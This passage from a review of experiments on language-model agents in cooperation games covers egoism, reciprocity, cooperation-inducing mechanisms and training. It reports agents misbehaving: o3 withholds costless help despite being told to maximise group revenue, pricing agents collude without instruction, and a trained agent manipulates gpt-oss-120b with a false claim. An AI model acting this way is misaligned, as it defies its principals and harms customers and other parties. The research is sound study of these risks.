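The last column counts against calling the reasoning models strong egoists. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated, yet it gave away 28 per cent in the dictator game, about as much as people do. A player who dislikes being ahead but expects others to defect would behave this way. So would a model that had learned separately that defecting is the textbook answer to one game and that sharing is normal in the other.

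Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps. With 15 steps, its contribution rate fell from 96 to 33 per cent. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one published example the last step was to "ensure self-interest". In that case the procedure supplied a selfish goal as well as time to think, so the result doesn't establish that reasoning alone caused the drop.

The repeated games give better evidence of conditional cooperation. GPT-4o's contributions began at about 95 per cent but fell as it played on with o1, and o1 contributed more when playing with GPT-4o. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, as an egoist among cooperators would. But all-o1 groups averaged 740 points over ten rounds, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups.

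### Small models compared with people

In August 2026, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. People cooperate 20 to 50 per cent of the time on average in published experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, but none of the twelve models fell in that range over ten rounds. Ten cooperated at least 73 per cent of the time, and the other two at most 7 per cent. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), several small models also cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time when their partners kept changing, while people in that situation averaged 28.5 per cent.

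The models were better at imitating how people start a public goods game than how they continue it. Eight of the eleven models with enough data were close to the human first-round contribution of about half. People then contribute less over time, but seven models contributed more, three did not change and only one contributed less. The set-up allowed a human-like decline, because the contributions of a simple program that imitates conditional cooperators fell from 48 to 7 per cent in the same game.

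Letting the models punish each other significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, whereas it usually raises contributions among people. The models that spent most on punishment tended to have the largest falls in contributions.

Some of these models did not pursue any consistent payoff. Qwen3-4B never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma but contributed everything in the public goods game. In a version of the ultimatum game that paid responders 40 points for refusing, Qwen3-8B accepted offers of 10 points. Only one model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, refused offers below 40 and accepted the rest.

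Other AI agents may have been repeating patterns in their training data from the usual version of a game. Bin Tareaf changed the Prisoner's Dilemma so that cooperating always gave the higher payoff. Qwen3-32B then cooperated in each of the first nine rounds but defected 32 per cent of the time in the last. People often defect in the last round of the original game, but in this version defecting gained nothing.

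These results say little about the most capable models, which are far larger.

### Strategies that newer models write

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and turned them into computer programs. The programs played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. Zúñiga Bolívar used the payoffs to simulate populations of 12 agents in which types with higher payoffs tend to replace others until only one type is left.

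When the three types started in equal numbers, cooperative agents took over most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. This shows that the cooperative strategies the models wrote had higher payoffs, not that the models are disposed to cooperate, because the prompt told them which attitude to write for. The aggressive strategies' payoffs were only 45 to 93 per cent as high, so a strong egoist who had to pick one of the two kinds would have picked a cooperative one.

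The advantage depended on conditions. When two-thirds of the agents started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves were flipped at random, aggressive agents took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs, compared with about 67 per cent if the types had earned the same. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites an experiment by Willis and colleagues in which newer models led to worse outcomes for populations of hundreds of agents, and leaves open why the results differ.

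### Dividing money for oneself or for a user

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models play the ultimatum game for sums from $10 to $10,000. In some prompts the model played for itself, and in others it advised a user. The other player was either a person or another AI. The prompts described the game and asked how much to propose or accept, without naming a goal.

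| Model | Average offer | Lowest share it would accept, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

GPT-5 mini behaved most like a strong egoist who believes everyone else is one too. When playing for itself, it offered a human responder about 17 per cent of a 10-dollar stake. Many people reject offers that low, so a strong egoist who knew how people behave would have offered more.

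The average for Llama 3.3 obscures a large difference between its own offers and its advice. With 10 dollars at stake and an AI as responder, it offered about 92 per cent when playing for itself but advised users to offer about 20 per cent. A business that tested the model by having it play for itself might conclude that it would give the business's money away, even though it advised users to offer far less.

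Generous offers can come from self-interest rather than kindness. Many of the models' written explanations described rejection as the main danger. Mistral, for example, advised a user to keep 1 dollar and offer an AI 9, so that the user would at least get something. Such an explanation may not reveal what produced the offer, but if it does, the advice reflects poorly calculated egoism rather than altruism.

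### Estimating a model's preferences

Economists can also fit the formulas for social preferences to a model's choices. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o play the ultimatum game, a trust game and a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. They varied the payoffs and asked what GPT-4o expected the other player to do. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu compare the resulting estimates of GPT-4o's social preferences with estimates for people.

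| Weight | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of being ahead (β) | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Dislike of being behind (α) | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Kantian concern (κ) | about 0 | 0.10 |

These estimates, which suggest guilt about winning, describe how GPT-4o behaved in these games better than they describe any trade-off it was making. A weight is useful only if it predicts what happens when the payoffs change, and GPT-4o's choices hardly responded to payoffs. In the 3-2-1-0 game, a player with a β of 0.67 returns cooperation until the temptation payoff passes about 6 dollars and then defects, whereas a model that ignores payoffs would still cooperate at 60 dollars.

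GPT-4o's expectations about the other player also had little connection with its moves. Chen and colleagues call such models "nice but naïve". Telling GPT-4o to be purely self-interested changed its average behaviour only modestly and did not make it respond to payoffs. Retraining it on worked examples did make it respond to them.

Risk preferences also matter, because cooperating with a stranger risks the sucker's payoff. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested were risk averse when choosing investments. A risk-averse model might defect out of caution, which would look the same as defecting out of greed.

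### What the prompt asks for

If a researcher tells a model to earn as many points as it can and it defects in a single-round game, it has followed its instructions, and the result measures how well it plays an egoist. To learn about the model's disposition, the researcher has to leave the goal open, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues and Araujo and Uhlig did. Even then, the model has to supply a goal, perhaps from the textbook assumption that players want points or from the habits of a polite assistant.

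A prompt can also push a model towards selfish choices without ordering it to be selfish. In *Uncovering Strategic Egoism Behaviors in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 880 workplace scenarios that rewarded bending the rules. In one, a media editor receives an anonymous tip about contaminated baby formula and can win promotion by publishing the tip before checking it. The models made egoistic choices 68 per cent of the time on average.

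Six of the seven options in every scenario were egoistic, so a model choosing at random would have picked an egoistic option 86 per cent of the time. The average model did so less often. Comparisons between models are more useful. On the same scenarios, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose egoistic options 38 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 89 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also found that models that made fewer egoistic choices generally did better on tests of toxic language and truthfulness, which suggests that the choices reflect something broader than these scenarios. This evidence is weak because it comes from only nine models.

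### Small changes in wording

People also respond to wording, but a new name for a game can change what they expect others to do. Some of the prompt changes that affect language models give no information about how others will play. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order in which the prompt listed the two moves, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. Asking Qwen3-8B to think step by step lowered its rate by 99 percentage points.

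In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour under some descriptions of a game predicts its behaviour under others. They wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven tasks without changing the payoffs. For each model, they fitted a rule linking payoffs to choices under some descriptions, applied it to a new description, and compared it with a rule fitted to that description itself. On their scale, 0 means the two rules predicted choices equally well and 1 is the largest possible difference.

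The average was 0.05 for choices between lotteries, but 0.46 for public goods games, 0.48 for ultimatum games and about 0.53 for dictator and trust games. So estimates of a model's social preferences are much less likely to carry over than estimates of its choices between lotteries. Most of the models were small or old. DeepSeek-R1 did well, but Dong and colleagues tested it only on tasks that involve little fairness or trust.

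Agents often fill in forms that already contain a suggested value, which can also change their choices. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, had seven models, including GPT-5.4, decide how many tokens to take from a shared resource. The models were more likely to choose a number if it was already filled in, even 26, which wasn't the best choice for a selfish player or for the group. The same model could follow the suggestion under one wording and almost ignore it under another. The researchers had switched off the GPT models' reasoning, which might have weakened the effect.

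A model may also misunderstand the game. Pham and colleagues tested seven models in the race game, where players choose between SAFE and UNSAFE development. Some models could recall the rules but lost track of who was ahead or miscalculated expected payoffs, and giving them the correct arithmetic changed their later moves. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play responded differently to their opponents' moves and to being ahead or behind, so an average rate close to that of humans is poor evidence that a model has human-like motives.

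### Withholding help that costs nothing

The hardest results to explain come from a game without a dilemma. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten agents had tasks that required information held by the others. Sending information cost nothing and the sender kept a copy, but only the receiver earned money from it. Every agent had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. Groups running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent as many tasks as perfectly cooperative agents would have. Groups running on o3-mini completed 50 per cent, and those on the more capable o3 completed only 17 per cent.

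To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95 per cent, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached 15 per cent. The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. It also did badly at answering automatic requests, but it had answered 95 per cent of requests in the ordinary game, so the large number of automatic requests may have been part of the problem.

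A strong egoist playing for its own revenue would be indifferent between sending and withholding, so strong egoism is consistent with what o3 did but doesn't predict it. An agent with any concern for the others would send the information, and so would one that followed its instructions. Rivalry could explain the withholding, since an agent that enjoys being ahead gains when others fail. But models that had withheld information shared much more when sending it earned a small bonus, which suggests that their own payoff also affected their choices.

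### Where each assumption predicts well

Strong egoism is most accurate for some reasoning models in single-round games with clear payoffs, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma or GPT-5 mini as a responder. It is also a reasonable first guess for an agent instructed to maximise its user's money, if the agent understands the game. It is wrong about GPT-4o and many small models, which cooperate when defecting would give them a higher payoff.

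Behaviourally informed egoism correctly implies that predicting behaviour requires knowing which agent is playing, and it fits the way GPT-4o and o1 adjusted to each other. But the mix of player types it assumes for humans doesn't apply to AI agents. A human population contains egoists, conditional cooperators and people in between, while copies of one model given the same prompt often act almost identically. In Bin Tareaf's Prisoner's Dilemma, five of the twelve models cooperated in every round of every run, and one never cooperated.

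This matters for the cooperation threshold. Suppose 70 per cent of the agents in a market run on one model that reciprocates cooperation, and the rest always defect. If an update or a new prompt makes that model defect, the share of conditional cooperators falls to zero at once. A change that large in a human population would require most people to change their minds separately.

Neither strong egoism nor behaviourally informed egoism predicts that the order of two options will determine whether an agent cooperates, or that an agent will withhold help its user has asked for when it loses nothing by giving it. The best available evidence about these failures comes from testing the particular model with the prompt, tools and partners it will have in use, and repeating the test whenever any of these changes.

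## Getting AI agents to cooperate by rules or by training

Someone who wants AI agents to cooperate can change the rules of the game or train the agents differently. Changing the rules works with strong egoists, because a good rule makes cooperating the most profitable choice. Training gives agents preferences that lead them to cooperate even when defecting would earn more.

### Rules for agents that want only points

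Tewolde and colleagues tested rules on six models, each told to earn as many points for itself as it could. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They played four dilemmas in every combination:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma had the 3-2-1-0 payoffs.
- In a public goods game for three, each point contributed returned half a point to every player.
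- In a trust game, one player chose whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Sharing gave both players 10 points, and keeping everything gave the second player 20.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player named a price from 2 to 5 dollars. If the prices differed, both received the lower one, but the player who had named it got 2 dollars extra and the other lost 2. Naming 4 against 5 therefore earned 6, and repeated undercutting leads selfish players down to 2.

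Without a mechanism to support cooperation, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o cooperated more often, about half the time, though less in the public goods game. Since the models were following instructions, their choices are weak evidence of their disposition.

Tewolde and colleagues then added the mechanisms that can sustain cooperation among selfish players. Under repetition, each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another with the same partner. Under reputation, partners changed every round, and agents saw their new partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners. For mediation and contracts, each agent drafted a proposal, the agents voted, and they played under the winning proposal.

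The table gives average payoffs across the four dilemmas, on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
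| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

### Why the mechanisms differed in practice

All these mechanisms can support full cooperation in theory, but some make it much easier to reach than others.

Contracts require the least from agents because the group needs only one good draft and can vote down the bad ones. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the drafts would have made cooperating at least as profitable as defecting whatever the others did, so an agent under such a contract would not have to predict their behaviour. Mediation did slightly worse because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which choice was best and then picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

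Reputation demands the most of agents, because each has to interpret a stranger's record and trust future strangers to interpret its own. The models mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58 per cent of their explanations. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had just defected, but they also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. A good record therefore didn't benefit an agent, so it had no selfish reason to build one. Showing more of the history made matters worse. Cooperation under reputation also rose when future rounds became less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts for egoists.

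### What happens when users switch to better-scoring models

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population whose users gradually switch to the models that score best. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o dies out because the other models exploit it, and cooperation, already rare, nearly disappears. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that defect or make mistakes lose users, and cooperation becomes almost universal.

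This is the strongest argument for rules. In Ao and Wu's model, the success of cooperation-only AI erodes the preferences that make people want it. Here, cooperation doesn't depend on anyone's kindness, so competition can't undermine it by eroding those preferences. However, the simulated users could choose only among six general-purpose models, and Tewolde and colleagues leave open how well the mechanisms would work against agents built to exploit them.

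Enforcement in the experiment was also perfect, because the software recorded every move correctly, made every payment and carried out each mediator's plan as announced. Outside the laboratory, a contract won't restrain egoists if courts enforce it too rarely. A mediator can also fail, for example by sometimes cooperating by mistake when it should defect for a player who delegates alone. If it makes this mistake more than half the time, a selfish player earns more by defecting against somebody who has delegated than by delegating as well. Rules also work only for behaviour that somebody can check. It is easy to write a contract that penalises defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but much harder to write one that penalises an agent for withholding useful information.

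### Telling agents that they are alike

Another way to get selfish agents to cooperate is to change what they believe about each other. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told each of nine models how similar it was to the other player, from 0 to 100 per cent, and then had it play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose Row believes that Column will match Row's move with probability b and will otherwise defect. In the 3-2-1-0 game, cooperating gives Row 2b on average and defecting gives 1, so Row should cooperate if b is above one half. The arithmetic is the same as for homo moralis, with b in place of the moral weight κ, but here Row is purely selfish and b is a belief about Column.

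Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because Row's choice is evidence of what a similar player will choose. Under causal decision theory, only what Row's choice *causes* matters, so Row should defect even against a near-perfect copy.

Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0, reached full cooperation between 60 and 80, and always cooperated at 100. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 but never at 100, and GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout. The models' written reasoning dealt mostly with their own payoffs and rarely with the total for both players.

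The weakness of this approach is that the score can be meaningless. When the researchers told the models that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 identified it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated at a score of 100. People can make a similar mistake, since they are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday. An agent's owner could therefore invent a high score to exploit other agents.

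Real scores gave mixed results. When Kundu and colleagues calculated similarity from the models' answers to moral questions, the models achieved about 73 per cent of the possible gain from cooperating. When they used answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, the figure was 2 per cent. The method also worked poorly in games with more than two players.

### Training a model to be selfish or moral

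Lu and colleagues tried to change the preferences themselves. They generated 400 Prisoner's Dilemmas with random payoffs, in which the second player sees the first player's move, and wrote out a strong egoist's reasoning and best choice for each. They retrained GPT-4o on these examples to make a selfish version, and made a moral version in the same way from the choices of a homo moralis with a κ of one half. In most of the examples, the intended type would choose differently from other types, such as an altruist, so that the model would not learn another type's preferences instead.

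The table shows how the two versions then played, including in two games they had not trained on. In the last row, accepting gives the responder 15 points and the proposer 85, while refusing gives each 10.

| Choice | Strong egoist | Selfish version | Moral version | Original GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | 0% | 89% | 98% | 31% |
| Shares the returns in the trust game | 0% | 55% | 88% | 95% | 33% |
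| Accepts the 15 points | 100% | 0% | 2% | 54% | 81% |

The selfish version behaved like an egoist when it played second in the game it had trained on, but not elsewhere. It was more generous than people in the trust game, and it always chose 10 points over 15, which no egoist would do.

The moral version's average in the Prisoner's Dilemma was close to the original's, but its choices depended more on the payoffs. In five of the six games, it always cooperated after the first player had cooperated. In the sixth, where T was 90, R was 45 and S was 10, it did so only 32 per cent of the time. This makes sense on Kantian grounds, because if everyone cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, each player would average 50 points across the two roles, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation.

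Lu and colleagues also asked the models about a self-driving car that must sacrifice either its passengers or 20 pedestrians. The selfish version rated its willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives at 87.5 out of 100 when riding with a coworker, but at only 20 when riding with a relative. The moral version's ratings were 67 and 66. Lu and colleagues interpret the selfish version's change as self-interest responding to higher stakes. But the buyer is in the car in both cases, so a strong egoist should refuse both times. The selfish version seems to have learned to favour its family rather than to care only about itself.

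Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained models by rewarding moral choices instead of showing them worked examples. They used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, basing some rewards on a rule about how to act and others on the total payoff to both players. They found that this training could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of what it learned carried over to other games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that those games were too similar to the training game to prove that the lesson generalises. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that the objection is serious, since their selfish version behaved differently from one simple game to the next.

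### Kind agents among greedy ones

Even if moral training carries over perfectly, it can leave an agent open to exploitation. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites studies in which ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but also made models easier for selfish players to exploit. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) measured how much an agent can lose this way.

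In one of the games, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands determine who values each coin at 10 points and who values it at 1. The players exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests. They earn the most together by being honest about their hands and giving every coin to the player who values coins more.

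Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, each rewarded for its own points, asked for everything. Piche and colleagues trained a second group on the two players' combined points, and a third to reciprocate. For the third group, they added a term to the usual learning rule that reinforces moves that help the partner when the agent has been doing well lately, and moves that hurt the partner when the agent has been doing badly. These agents end up playing something like tit-for-tat.

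| Agent | Points against its own kind | Points against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent earns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on combined points | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Trained to reciprocate | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

A greedy agent earns more than a kind one whether it meets a kind agent or a greedy one, so users who choose agents by their earnings will abandon the kind ones until everyone gets 27.5. Reciprocators can avoid this outcome. If they and greedy agents meet at random, the figures in the table imply that reciprocators earn more than greedy agents once they make up about 10 per cent of the population.

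Piche and colleagues also trained a new agent to earn as much as it could from a fixed opponent. When the opponent was gpt-oss-120b running with little reasoning, the agent sometimes learned to insist that scissors beat rock, and gpt-oss-120b accepted the claim and gave up coins. Against the reciprocators, the agent learned to cooperate.

Reciprocal training is still unreliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and when the researchers tried the method on Olmo 3, a model from another family, its output became malformed. An owner can also undo any such training. Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning eroded models' initial cooperative habits, and Lu and colleagues needed only 400 examples to produce a version of GPT-4o that never returned cooperation. Training therefore protects other people only if the owner wants to keep it or if reciprocity benefits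 the owner.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

Cooperation may be good only for the players, but all these remedies assume that it is good overall. Suppose Ann's and Ben's agents sell to the same customers and cooperate by keeping prices high. This raises each seller's profit from 1 dollar to 2 but costs the customers 3 dollars in total. Sellers and customers together would be a dollar better off if both agents defected, which here means competing on price.

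*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a study in which Sara Fish and colleagues found that language models setting prices colluded without being told to. Keppo, Li and colleagues then tested when such collusion breaks down in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). They told sellers running on DeepSeek-R1 to maximise profit over either a long or a short period.

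| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| Two, one with less market data | 7% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

All these agents pursued only their own profit, so selfishness alone doesn't protect customers. Under the folk theorem, patient egoists can sustain high prices just as they can sustain any other cooperation. Customers are safest when sellers are both selfish and short-sighted, or when there are many sellers.

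A kind seller may be worse for customers than a selfish one. Lu and colleagues had pairs of their models set prices in a market where the competitive price was 1.47 and a monopolist would charge 1.93. They ran each pairing only three times per prompt, so small differences may be due to chance.

| Both sellers | Prompt stresses long-run profit | Prompt encourages undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
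| Selfish version | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral version | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The original GPT-4o, which cooperates readily in other games, charged customers the most. The morally trained version charged the least, so the training appears to have reduced prices. However, its price rose by 20 cents when the prompt stressed long-run profit, so an owner can undo some of the restraint by changing the prompt.

The formula behind the training does not easily explain the low prices either. A homo moralis seller considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price, and that profit is highest at the monopoly price. The formula leaves out the customers' interests because customers are not players in the game. In a single round of this market, two sellers with a κ of one half would each charge about 1.71, while two strong egoists would charge 1.47. A model that had learned the formula properly would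 therefore have been worse for customers than the selfish version.

The other remedies carry the same risk. Two sellers who adopt a mediator that sets both their prices have formed a cartel, and a contract that penalises whoever undercuts is a price-fixing agreement. Two sellers who learn that they are near-copies of each other have a selfish reason to keep prices high. Tewolde and colleagues and Kundu and colleagues both warn that their methods could help agents collude.

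Where agents set prices, a regulator may therefore want to make cooperation harder. Keppo and colleagues suggest limiting the data that sellers share, which the US Justice Department targeted in its case against the software company RealPage. They also suggest encouraging sellers to use different kinds of algorithm. When a patient language model competed with a simpler learning program, prices were only 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not help, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead and prices stayed 21 per cent above the competitive level.

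Such measures target collusion between rival sellers. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research on another kind of collusion, in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. A ban on price-fixing agreements would not stop this, because the platform and the sellers make no agreement.
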